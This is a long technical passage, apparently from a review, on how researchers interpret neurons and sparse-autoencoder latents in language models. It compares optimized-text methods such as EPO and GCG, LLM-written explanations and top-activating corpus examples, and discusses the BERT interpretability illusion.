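p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ∝ p_LM(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) · E[exp(β f(x)) | t₁ … tᵢ]

where E is the average over all the ways in which the language model might finish the text. The rule favours tokens that tend to lead to strongly activating texts. This average is also out of reach, and the simplest substitute is exp(β f) for the text so far. Suppose that after "the fridge" the model gives "door" a probability of 50% and "magnet" 1%, and that the unit's activation would be 0 with "door" and 5 with "magnet". At β = 1, the weights become 0.5 and 0.01 · e⁵ ≈ 1.48, so "magnet" is now three times as likely as "door". Beam search is a cruder version that keeps only the most activating continuations.

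Writing from left to right makes words of several tokens easier to complete. A search that swaps single tokens fails to find "marzipan" because "marz" alone doesn't raise the activation. A language model that has just written "marz" will almost certainly write "ipan" next, but it still has to choose "marz" first. The exact rule would favour "marz" because it can lead to "marzipan", but the simple substitute does so only if the search looks a few tokens ahead.

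Amplifying a unit inside the model while it writes produces text that shows what the unit causes, which can differ from what activates it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE latent that makes the model write words associated with reputation but has no simple interpretation in terms of its inputs. Finding out whether the text activates the unit still requires feeding it back into the unmodified model and measuring the activation.

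### Sentences written from a description

A simpler approach doesn't require access to the language model's generation process. A researcher gives the model a description of what the unit might detect, asks for sentences that fit, and measures the unit's activation on each one.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, built a method called SASC around this idea. It runs the unit on every three-word phrase in a corpus, shows GPT-3 a random 30 of the 50 most activating phrases, and asks for five possible descriptions. For each description, GPT-3 then writes ten related sentences and ten unrelated ones. The score is

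(average f on related sentences − average f on unrelated sentences) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the unit's activation on the corpus. SASC keeps the description with the highest score. The score is meant to test the description, but the sentences are also what feature visualization is after, readable text with a known activation.

To check the method, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial units with known correct descriptions, such as text related to maths. SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions, compared with 75% when GPT-3 summarized the phrases but the summaries weren't tested by measuring the activation on written sentences. The gradient-based method that Poerner and colleagues published in 2018 recovered about 9%.

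These units suited SASC unusually well. Each one measured how close a text was to a short phrase in an embedding space, so a short phrase was guaranteed to describe it. Atkinson and Feucht also point out in *Automated Interpretability* (2024) that the corpus phrases came from the same collection of datasets as the units, which may have inflated the accuracy.

On real units in BERT, SASC's descriptions had an average score of 1.6, compared with 1.0 for descriptions by people. But SASC, unlike the people, had used this score to choose its descriptions. The scores fell in deeper layers. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SASC describes only the inputs with the largest responses and that it assumes a unit has a concise description.

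When a language model writes sentences to activate an SAE latent, they often fail to do so. In July 2024, EleutherAI, Paulo's research group, tested 300 descriptions of GPT-2 latents by having a language model write ten sentences for each. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, the sentences didn't activate the latent. Either the model wrote poor examples, or the descriptions left out context needed to activate the latent. In their paper later that year, Paulo and colleagues mostly scored descriptions using text from a corpus instead.

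The descriptions of features are often inaccurate. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) took these descriptions literally and checked whether each neuron activates on all the strings that refer to the described concept and on no others. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates. A model that writes from such a description may produce text that fits the description but doesn't activate the feature.

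### Writing again after each measurement

The language model can also use the measurements to correct its description of the feature. According to OpenAI's post on the GPT-2 XL work, scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and then revised its descriptions based on the activations these produced. An agent (a language model that chooses its own next step) can repeat this as often as needed.

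MAIA, a 2024 agent for studying image networks, is an example of this loop. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, GPT-4V can retrieve the images that most activate a unit, generate new ones from a text prompt, edit them, and record the results before planning another experiment. If a unit seems to respond to dogs on beaches, the agent can generate images of a dog on snow and of an empty beach. On artificial units with known answers, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people with the same tools.

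The loop should be simpler for text, because the agent can write the input directly instead of relying on an image generator. However, newer work on text still relies heavily on corpora. *NeuronScope* (2026), a multi-agent system for describing polysemantic neurons, drafts its descriptions from the corpus segments with the highest activations. For each component of a neuron's behaviour, it searches for the description that best predicts activations on held-out data. Separate descriptions should also help with writing test sentences, since a single description of two unrelated features would be vague or cover only one.

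### Alternating gradient search with rewriting

A language model that writes from a description of a feature may never try something the description omits. Gradient search isn't limited by the description, but it produces ungrammatical text and gets stuck when several tokens need to change together. *ContextBench* introduces two variants of EPO that alternate between gradient search and rewriting.

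In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o receives the current prompts every 50 steps, ranked by activation, and writes new ones. It is told to write grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts and examples that reflect different guesses about the latent. It gets no description of the latent and no corpus examples. EPO then continues the search from GPT-4o's suggestions, so a fluent paraphrase is kept only if it scores well.

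EPO-Inpainting rewrites part of each prompt every 15 steps. It keeps the quarter of the tokens on which the latent is most active and keeps each of the others with 25% probability. LLaDA, a diffusion language model trained to restore masked tokens using the text on both sides, fills in the rest. In a 36-token prompt, about 16 tokens stay and 20 change at once. One weakness is that the method may replace a word that makes the latent active on a later token, if the latent is less active on the word itself.

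The rewriting adds little time. Based on the timings in the paper, a 150-step run of EPO alone takes about 160 seconds. Rewriting with LLaDA adds 5 or 6 seconds, and rewriting with GPT-4o adds about 20.

Only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted, as in the benchmark's comparison of EPO and GCG. GPT-4o also wrote texts on its own, given each latent's top corpus examples and an automatically generated description from Neuronpedia, a public database of latents. The table shows how often one method reached a higher activation than another. According to the appendix, these win rates cover only the 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B, out of 205 in total.

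| First method | Second method | Latents on which the first did better | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | Corpus examples | 95.1% | 92–99% |
| GPT-4o alone | Corpus examples | 17.3% | 9–26% |
| EPO-Assist | EPO | 57.0% | 47–66% |
| EPO-Inpainting | EPO | 60.0% | 51–70% |
| EPO-Inpainting | EPO-Assist | 56.0% | 46–66% |

(The appendix gives 95.9% for the first row, and the interval belongs to that figure.)

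Rewriting helps only slightly. EPO-Inpainting beat EPO on 60% of the latents, lost on 37%, and tied on the rest. The evidence for EPO-Assist is even weaker. Both variants gained most on latents that respond to many related words, where a rewriter can vary the text in many ways and still activate the latent.

GPT-4o's poor result is more surprising, because it had the corpus examples in front of it and could have stayed close to them. The filter explains some of this. More than half of its texts fell outside the permitted range, presumably because they were too predictable, and it had eligible texts for only 75 latents. But its average activation was low even without the filter, at 0.68 times the corpus maximum. (The averages need some caution, since one corpus example scored 35 times the supposed corpus maximum. The win rates don't have this problem, because they compare texts for the same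 latent.)

A second task in the benchmark suggests that GPT-4o's difficulty wasn't with writing. The task was to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that a language model would continue with a certain word, such as "injured" instead of "triumphant" for a hiker who reaches a summit. GPT-4o was given the word and beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories, compared with only 2.7% of the time on SAE latents. A language model can evidently write effective text when the target is described to it in words, but a researcher studying an SAE latent is still trying to find that description.

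### Why the two benchmarks disagree

EPO ranks far above GCG in *ContextBench* but below it in the ADAPT experiments by Cardoso and colleagues. The clearest difference is that only *ContextBench* filters for fluency. The filter removed about 60% of GCG's texts but only 10% of EPO's, so for some latents, the GCG text that activated the latent most strongly didn't count.

The filter can't be the whole explanation, though. Without it, GCG's texts in *ContextBench* still reached only 2.18 times the corpus maximum on average, compared with 3.33 for EPO's, even though EPO's average includes prompts optimized mainly for fluency.

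The benchmarks also differed in how many prompts each method worked on. *ContextBench* ran GCG as a version of EPO with a single prompt, while EPO worked on eight at once, so EPO probably tested about eight times as many candidates per step. In the ADAPT experiments, GCG had the advantage because it used six independent prompts. The winning method therefore had the more favourable setup in each benchmark.

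The results also depend on which activation is being maximized. *ContextBench* normally uses the highest activation at any token of a 36-token text, while Cardoso and colleagues use the activation at the last token of a much shorter text. When *ContextBench* instead maximized the average activation over the whole text, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even with the fluency filter. Neither method is therefore better in general. EPO is the safer choice for finding fluent text with a high activation somewhere in it, and several independent GCG runs are a strong alternative when any activating string is acceptable.

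### When the prior supplies the content

A text can be fluent, plausible and strongly activating, and still owe most of its content to the language model that wrote it. Generators for images raise the same concern, because they may draw grass under a lawn mower whether or not the unit responds to grass. For text, the formula at the start makes the problem exact. If x and x′ have the same activation, then

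p(x) / p(x′) = p_LM(x) / p_LM(x′)

When several texts activate a unit equally, the language model's own probabilities determine which one it writes. If a unit responds only to the word "magnet", samples will also mention iron, compasses and magnetic fields, because texts about magnets usually do. A reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the unit detects physics.

Measuring the activation answers part of this objection, because it shows whether the text a model expects to work does activate the unit. Many of the sentences in the EleutherAI experiment failed to do so. Measurement also lets the search correct for a mistaken description. In *ContextBench*, the wrong description of the latent for the number "1" misled GPT-4o but not the EPO methods, which never received it and used the gradient to find an idea that GPT-4o had missed.

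Top corpus examples can mislead a writer in the same way. For the celebrity latent, someone asked to continue the pattern would naturally write about other recent stars and miss the famous people from the past who activated it more strongly. This result shows that the description "recent celebrities" is too narrow, but it doesn't prove that historical figures generally activate the latent more. The latent may respond to fame in general, and a few names may be especially effective.

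Measuring a feature's activation on generated sentences can't reveal other kinds of text that activate it. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't". If a language model writes only sentences with "don't stop", they will all activate the latent, but the test won't show that "won't stop" activates it too. Sampling more sentences from the same description may not help, because the model still tends to write the same kinds of sentences.

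A high activation also doesn't identify which part of a sentence caused it. SASC's unrelated sentences are a weak control for this. A unit that responds to "field" would pass a test for magnets, since sentences about magnets often contain "field" and unrelated ones rarely do. A better control is a sentence about magnets without "field", or one about a wheat field. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* uses this kind of control, with negative sentences similar to the positive ones, and reports that these expose wrong descriptions more effectively.

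Language models could in principle write these near misses too, but EleutherAI warns that they aren't good at consistently producing text that almost contains a concept. A corpus may be the better source, because no one wrote its sentences with the description in mind.

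## Top-activating dataset examples and why language research relies on them

To learn what a unit in a language model detects, most researchers run existing text through the model and read the passages on which the unit was most active, rather than generating new text. Image researchers do this too, but in language research these passages are usually the main evidence and often the only evidence.

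### Scanning a corpus

When a model processes a passage, every unit has an activation at every token, so one pass through a corpus provides the data for all units. For each unit, the researcher scores each passage, usually by the unit's highest activation at any token, and keeps the passages with the highest scores. Software then displays these passages in order of score, with the active tokens highlighted.

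In *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations* (2021), Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda scanned 82 million sentences for all 9,216 neurons in BERT's twelve layers. Saving one number for every sentence and neuron would have taken about 3 terabytes, so they gave each neuron a priority queue, a fixed-length list in which a sentence that activates the neuron more strongly replaces the weakest one. They then analysed the top 10,000 sentences for each neuron. For one neuron, 82% of these sentences came from a collection of tweets that made up only about 2% of the corpus, and words such as "lol" and "haha" were common among them.

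The way a scan reduces a passage to one number affects what the scan finds. Oba and colleagues used the average activation over all the tokens in a sentence. Averages over fewer tokens vary more, so short sentences are more likely to have extreme averages. In all eight examples they print, the top sentences are shorter on average than the corpus average of 18.9 tokens, and in six of them the average is below 9. One of these neurons is a "short sentence neuron", and averaging may account for at least some of its association with short sentences.

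They also examined how soon a scan could stop. Using 40 million sentences from Wikipedia, they counted how many new sentences entered the average neuron's top 1,000 after each additional 100,000. After about 2 million, they considered 96% of the list fixed and suggested that a scan could end around there. But new entries become rarer in any scan, because each sentence has to beat more predecessors. If the sentences arrive in random order, the 100,000 after the first 2 million should replace about 5% of the list, whatever the neuron responds to, and about 95% of the final list should still come from the remaining 38 million. Stopping early is safe only if the later sentences would show the same pattern as the earlier ones, which this count doesn't measure. For a neuron that responds to mentions of the United States, the list kept changing often even after millions of sentences.

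### Feature dashboards

Few researchers need to run a scan themselves, because websites publish the results as dashboards with one page per unit. A typical Neuronpedia page, according to the site's *SAE Features*, shows a latent's top activations, some statistics, the neurons correlated with it, and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Visitors can also enter their own text and see how strongly it activates the latent. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* explains that the site offers this test because the top examples can be misleading.

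The corpus behind a dashboard can be small. For one latent of Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia lists 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. They come from SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens, so the dashboard covers about one token in 200,000.

The page for this latent also has two explanations written by language models. GPT-4o mini describes the latent as responding to sentences that explain a document's purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes it more broadly, as responding to instructional text and transitions in tutorials. A sentence from the middle of a recipe might fit Claude's description but not GPT-4o mini's, so checking whether it activates the latent could help show which description is more accurate.

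### Explanations written and scored by language models

Automatic explanations of this kind became popular after 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht describe three steps. First, GPT-4 reads the 20 passages, out of 50,000, that most activate a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation. Then a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. Finally, the explanation is scored by the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

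Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.875, even though the simulator missed one of the two active tokens. Doubling all the predictions wouldn't change the score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

A stricter test replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model runs, then measures how much the model's output changes. Its score is

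1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron fixed at its average)

where the change is the average divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement. A perfect simulator scores 1, and one that is no better than the neuron's average scores 0. Because this test is expensive, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation.

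The scores were low and fell further in deeper layers and larger models. In layer 10, the average correlation was 0.147, even though the test passages included some that activate the neuron strongly. The researchers raised the average to 0.718 by explaining directions instead of neurons, but they had optimized those directions for this same score. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons, though it acknowledged that GPT-4's were worse than people's. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also tested whether neurons play the causal role that their explanations suggest, and found little or no evidence that they do, even for the most confident explanations.

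Scores can be low even when the passages are good evidence. GPT-4 may have summarized them badly, the simulator may have misapplied a good summary, or a polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation. Paulo and colleagues found SAE latents much more interpretable than neurons, which suggests that the low scores are partly due to the choice of unit.

Explanations have also become much cheaper. In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both less than one cent per latent. It put the cost with earlier methods at about $200,000, or 13 cents per latent. Paulo and colleagues introduced five cheaper ways to score explanations.

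### Current practice

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still describe inspecting top-activating dataset examples as the usual way to interpret units. Cardoso and colleagues call searching a dataset "the standard approach", and Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, write that researchers primarily inspect top-activating examples. Both groups are presenting something new, which gives them a reason to portray existing practice as limited. But Marcílio-Jr and Eler build their own system on such examples, and NeuronScope, a 2026 system for polysemantic neurons, also starts from the corpus segments with the highest activations.

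Marcílio-Jr and Eler built a map to help people explore large numbers of latents. They ran 1.7 million sentences through SmolLM2, a small language model, and collected the 16 contexts that most activated each of 36,864 latents. GPT-5 mini then wrote a short explanation of each latent, and their software arranged the latents on the map by the similarity of their explanations. The layout uses only the explanations, not the passages, so any error in an explanation also puts the latent in the wrong place.

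Some of the explanations seem to contain this kind of error. The researchers put double angle brackets around the active tokens to mark them for GPT-5 mini. One explanation describes a latent as responding to interface commands "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and another mentions emojis and arrows inside such brackets. GPT-5 mini presumably mistook the highlighting for part of the text, so although the passages were real, it described a feature that probably wasn't there.

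### Readable text and a dependable search

The most obvious reason to rely on a corpus is that its passages are usually readable, since people wrote most of them. A fluency penalty or a language model can make optimized text more natural, but corpus passages need neither. They are also inputs the model might really receive.

A readable passage doesn't always show what the unit detects. A passage of 128 tokens has a topic, a style, a grammatical structure and many individual words, and the unit could be responding to any of them. Oba and colleagues found their 10,000 sentences per neuron too varied and repetitive to interpret directly, so they used software to extract common phrases and grammatical patterns. One neuron's sentences consisted almost entirely of nouns, but many of the nouns were names such as "William" and "John", so the neuron could be responding to nouns in general or to people's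 names.

Scanning a corpus also avoids nearly all the search problems of optimization. A scan always finds the highest activation in the corpus, can't stop at a local optimum, and gives the same result when repeated. It doesn't need a gradient, so it doesn't matter that an inactive SAE latent has none. The corpus also already contains complete multi-token words, which a search that swaps single tokens often fails to find. Oba and colleagues chose corpus text over the gradient method of Poerner and colleagues partly because that method needs careful tuning and works only for a fixed text length. They also considered its output hard to interpret.

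Even research on optimized text depends on corpus scans. The corpus maxima that Cardoso and colleagues use to judge their searches came from Neuronpedia.

### A fixed cost and a cost per unit

The other main reason is the time needed to study many units. A scan takes nearly as long for one unit as for thousands, while optimization needs a separate search for each. A run of EPO took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on one GPU. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per run in their comparison of ADAPT with other methods. The table shows what these times imply for a single GPU.

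| Units to visualize | At 80 seconds each | At 200 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 latent | 80 seconds | 200 seconds |
| 16,000 latents (an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 2B) | 15 days | 37 days |
| 416,000 latents (an SAE of that size for each of its 26 layers) | 1.1 years | 2.6 years |
| 50 million latents | 127 years | 317 years |

The last row is plausible, since Neuronpedia offers a search over 50 million latents and other vectors. The two times come from different models and GPUs, so they don't show which method is faster.

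Thompson and colleagues expect optimization to take much less compute than a scan for a single unit. The difference depends on the size of the corpus. A run of EPO tests 76,800 prompts of 12 tokens each, or about 920,000 tokens. The 3.1 million tokens behind the Llama dashboard equal three or four such runs, so on the same model, a scan of that size would take less compute than EPO for about four or more units. For the 500 million tokens that Thompson and colleagues scanned for comparison with EPO, the two methods would take equal compute at about 540 units. Optimization therefore clearly takes less compute only for a few units or when the alternative is a large scan. These estimates leave out the computation of gradients and SAE latents, but including it probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

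A researcher who studies a latent with a public dashboard doesn't need to run a scan. But many units have no dashboard. Cardoso and colleagues point to directions found by other methods, and to circuits, which are groups of components that work together. A scan can cover these too, but researchers must rerun it for each new set of targets unless they saved the model's activations the first time.

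The one-time scan of the corpus only finds passages, and someone still has to interpret each unit. Oba and colleagues needed about 10 hours on eight GPUs for the whole scan, but extracting patterns took another five minutes per neuron, or 32 days for all 9,216 neurons if done one after another. Using language models to write explanations has greatly reduced this work, but they could explain optimized prompts equally well. For large surveys, a corpus therefore saves time in finding the text but doesn't make it easier to interpret.

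### What a corpus cannot supply

A scan can't find a trigger that its corpus doesn't contain. If a string occurs once in 10 million tokens, a corpus of 3.1 million tokens has only about a 27% chance of containing it. The corpus is usually smaller than the model's training data, as Cardoso and colleagues note, so the model may have learned a feature for which the scan has few or no examples. A larger corpus helps with rare strings such as the misspelling "exmaple", but much less with combinations that people hardly ever write. One such combination is "i.e. for example", which Thompson and colleagues found by optimization but not in their scan.

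More text also doesn't help when two properties always occur together. If every legal text in a corpus is in German and every German text is about law, a unit that detects German and a unit that detects legal language will have the same top passages. Optimization could in principle separate them, because adding German words would raise the activation of only one unit. But if the German unit also responds to German legal terms, the search could easily settle on those and leave the researcher unable to tell which property the unit detects.

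Cardoso and colleagues argue more generally that optimized inputs cause a unit to activate, whereas evidence from a corpus is only correlational. They cite work in which correlational methods produced plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters. This is a good reason to distrust plausible explanations, but it doesn't clearly favour optimization. A passage from a corpus also causes the activation when the model processes it. Neither a passage nor an optimized prompt shows by itself which of its properties matters, and optimized prompts often contain filler that has little to do with the feature. Optimization does have an advantage here, because it can produce inputs outside the corpus, including ones that break correlations found in the corpus.

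The pattern seen in a feature's top-activating passages can change when a researcher uses a different corpus, and those passages may not represent the ones that activate the feature more weakly.

### Dataset examples beside synthetic images

Image researchers also rely on dataset examples, and photographs help people more than synthetic images do in predicting which new photographs will activate a unit. But image researchers can often compare the two kinds of image. Olah and colleagues, for example, compared their synthetic images of dog fur with photographs, and the agent MAIA can both retrieve photographs and generate images.

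Dataset photographs contain things that merely appear alongside the feature, while synthetic images may contain artefacts of the search or its prior. A property that appears in both is less likely to be a coincidence or an artefact, and where the two disagree, researchers have a specific difference to test.

Language researchers can now make the same comparison for at least some units, as they did for the SAE latent that had seemed to respond to prohibitions. But Neuronpedia's documentation doesn't list optimized text as part of a dashboard. A visitor who doubts what the top passages suggest has to think of a better test sentence and type it in.

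## When top-activating examples show a false pattern

Neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT seems to detect three different things, depending on which text a researcher runs through the model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) started with questions from Quora. The questions that activated the neuron most were about the meaning of songs, including songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The neuron seemed to detect song titles, or perhaps the phrasing of such questions.

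In Wikipedia passages, the same neuron in the same model was most active on sentences about events with specific dates, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940 and talks about a football stadium on 16 June 2006. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each corpus showed a consistent pattern, but a researcher who scanned only one would have had no reason to suspect the other two patterns.

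### Sets of ten sentences

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT. About 164,000 came from Quora, 59,000 from Wikipedia passages collected for question answering, 204,000 from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,000 from online novels. For each sentence they kept one vector of 768 numbers, the last layer's output at a special token that BERT places before every input. They treated each entry as a neuron. For comparison, they also ranked the sentences along random directions in the same space.

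Members of the team then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from a single corpus. A set contained the ten sentences with the highest activation for a neuron, the ten with the highest activation along a random direction, or ten picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing the corpus but not which of the three kinds of set it was. A pattern could be any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, such as a topic, a phrase or similar length.

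| Sentences in the set | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns included nested quotation marks on Quora, Olympic facts on Wikipedia and flirtation in novels. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after merging those with the same meaning.

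These samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original paper gives no confidence intervals. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. Top-activating sentences therefore clearly show patterns more often than random ones, but the rate for neurons could still be up to about 20 percentage points higher or lower than the rate for random directions.

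The number of neurons is also uncertain. Bolukbasi and colleagues write that they annotated 25 neurons, but their counts for the four corpora add up to 25 sets. Comparing a neuron's patterns across corpora requires more than one set per neuron, so there were probably fewer than 25 neurons.

### Patterns in random directions

In the experiment, the top sentences for random directions showed patterns about as often as those for neurons, and the patterns covered about as many sentences, even though BERT's training had no role in choosing the random directions. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with any particular direction that BERT might use for a feature.

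With only the random sentences as a control, the same results would have looked like strong evidence that neurons have meanings. Suppose that a unit is equally likely to detect a feature or to be meaningless, and that a real detector always shows a pattern. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing a pattern = odds before × 1 / P(pattern | meaningless unit)

If meaningless units show a pattern 14% of the time, as random sentences do, then finding a pattern raises the probability that a unit is a real detector from 50% to 88%. But if they show one 82% of the time, as random directions do, the probability rises only to 55%. A pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore very weak evidence that one of these neurons detects anything.

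Neurons inside a layer might do better in this comparison, but the experiment didn't include them. The 768 numbers are the output of a whole layer, and the next computation usually starts by taking weighted sums of all of them, so there is little reason for a single entry to be more meaningful than any other direction. Neurons inside a layer each pass through their own nonlinear function, which makes the network more likely to use them individually.

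### Three ways to arrange a concept

A random direction can show a pattern because of the way BERT arranges sentences. Imagine the 768-dimensional space as a flat map on which every sentence is a point, with each corpus in its own area. A unit's activation is how far east a sentence lies. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a concept can appear on such a map:

- A global concept becomes more common toward the east wherever one starts. If this is true of mathematics, the unit provides information about mathematics in any text.
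- A dataset-level concept becomes more common toward the east only within the area of one corpus. Questions about songs might do so on Quora, while going east among the novels has no such effect.
- A local concept is only a cluster. Sentences about cooking might all lie in one small area, so someone travelling east would pass through them and then leave them behind.

The ten easternmost Quora questions may well lie close together, at the eastern edge of Quora's area of the map. If neighbouring sentences have similar topics, these ten will share a topic even if "east" has no meaning. The ten northernmost questions will share a different topic, and the easternmost sentences from novels, which are in another part of the map, will share a third. On this account, nearly any direction in nearly any corpus produces a pattern, which is what the annotators found.

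### Separate corpora and similar neighbours

In a two-dimensional plot of the real vectors, the four corpora formed separate clusters, even though two of them come from Wikipedia. A linear classifier also distinguished most of the corpora with high accuracy. These results support the first part of the explanation, that top sentences from different corpora come from different regions.

However, different regions are misleading only if they activate the neuron to a similar degree. If one corpus activates it much more strongly, that corpus is better evidence about what the neuron responds to most. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations for every neuron and every pair of corpora, and the ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more than every top sentence from the other. If the corpora were merged in those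 cases, the top ten sentences would all come from one corpus and show a single consistent pattern.

The researchers tested whether top sentences resemble one another because they are neighbours. They used all 768 numbers to find the ten nearest neighbours of each top sentence, then compared the sentence's similarity to these neighbours with its similarity to the other top sentences. Their locality score is 1 if the two distributions of similarities match and 0 if they don't overlap. It averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). They conclude that the patterns arise primarily from local similarity. But both scores are close to zero, so the result seems to be better evidence that local similarity contributes to the patterns than that it is their main source.

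A few unusual sentences could also produce the same patterns repeatedly. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of questions farthest from all the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. The song questions for neuron 221, with their nested quotation marks, look much like these outliers. But Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the illusion persisted when they removed the most distant 10% of questions, though they give no figures.

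The paper also attributes the false patterns partly to the annotators' imagination. Annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns, with one finding an average of 0.56 per set and another 1.6. But imagination probably explains less than the other two causes. If annotators had invented the patterns, they should have found almost as many in the random sentences, which they labelled without knowing they were random.

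### Directions that keep their meaning

The experiment also found evidence of global concepts. For each neuron, the researchers sorted a corpus by activation, divided it into five equal groups, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. If a token's counts rise or fall steadily across the groups, the token is related to the neuron's direction. Five random counts would rise or fall steadily 1.7% of the time.

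Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of the neuron–token pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.6% showed the same trend, rising or falling, in all four corpora. Most of these trends therefore depend on the corpus. Still, 1.6% is about 25 times the share expected if the trends in the four corpora were independent, and it equals about 15 of the 915 tokens for the average neuron.

The tokens with the most consistent trends were mostly function words. "Can" had a consistent trend in every corpus for 120 neurons, and "is" did for 99. Someone who reads ten sentences about songs is unlikely to notice that "can" is more or less common in them than usual, so they may overlook the property that holds across corpora.

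Top-activating sentences can also hide a real feature. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of a direction that combines ten global concepts. If its top ten sentences include one for each concept, an annotator will see no pattern and call the direction meaningless.

### False patterns and incomplete ones

Neuron 221 might be polysemantic. If it responds to song questions, dated events and people reaching into their pockets, then each corpus showed some of what it responds to. The results for random directions make this explanation less convincing, because a random direction would also seem to respond to several unrelated things, even though training hadn't assigned it any features. Researchers proposed that networks store more features than they have dimensions partly to explain polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues suggest that some of the evidence for this idea could come from descriptions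 that change with the corpus.

A direct test would place the same feature in text from a different corpus, for example by rewriting the dated events as Quora questions. If the neuron responds to dates, these questions should activate it strongly, but if the pattern came from that region of Wikipedia, they might not. The 2021 experiment doesn't include such a test, so we can't tell whether the three patterns for neuron 221 are false or only incomplete.

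It is also unclear how far the results apply to other models and units. The annotations cover only the last layer of BERT, although an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that the illusion occurs there too. Using one vector per sentence hides which tokens were active, which researchers can now normally see. When a dashboard highlights those tokens, a reader can often tell that an SAE latent responds to one word, and so can ignore the topic of the sentence. The four corpora were much narrower than the mixtures of web text, books and code used for most current dashboards.

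### Later tests on neurons and random latents

There seems to be no exact replication on another model, and Shi and colleagues cite none in their account. Later studies have tested parts of the problem.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses the BERT result. It studies neurons that make one particular next token more likely, and argues that these should behave more consistently than neurons in general. Their effect on the output also provides evidence that doesn't depend on top examples. For every neuron, the prompts that activated it most came from at least two parts of the Pile. This rules out a pattern from a single source, but two sources can share a topic or style, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

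For SAE latents, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes close to the random-direction control. It compares fully trained SAEs with versions whose directions, according to Shi and colleagues, barely move from their random starting values. On an automated test of how well descriptions of latents predict their activity, the random versions scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. They also scored nearly the same on two other standard tests. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result for latents of networks with random parameters.

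Local similarity may explain part of this too. A sparse latent is active only on inputs that lie far along its direction, and if those inputs are neighbours, they probably share something that a language model can describe. The parallel with BERT isn't exact, because a high score means that the description also works on new text, so the pattern is real in that sense. The result shows that a latent can have an accurate description without being a feature that the SAE learned from the model. According to Shi and colleagues, some tests that use latents to control a model's behaviour on a specific task do distinguish trained SAEs from the random versions.

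### Descriptions of SAE latents on new text

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closest to repeating the comparison between corpora, and its results are reassuring. The researchers took latents from two Llama models, described each latent based on a large collection of chat conversations, and applied the latents to 1,000 texts each from the Pile, biology abstracts and GPT-5 answers. A language model judged which texts fitted each latent's description, and the researchers compared its judgments with the texts that activated the latent.

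They used the F1 score, which is 1 only if the two lists of texts match exactly. The scores were similar on all three sets of texts. If the descriptions depended on chat data as heavily as the BERT patterns depended on their corpora, the scores should have been much higher for GPT-5's answers, which closely resemble that data, than for the biology abstracts.

However, the sample probably favoured stable latents. For each dataset, the researchers chose 100 latents that were active in more than 10% of its texts, which excludes rare latents and those active only in chat conversations. The scores could also be similar without being high, and the study suggests that improving them would require more fundamental changes to SAEs.

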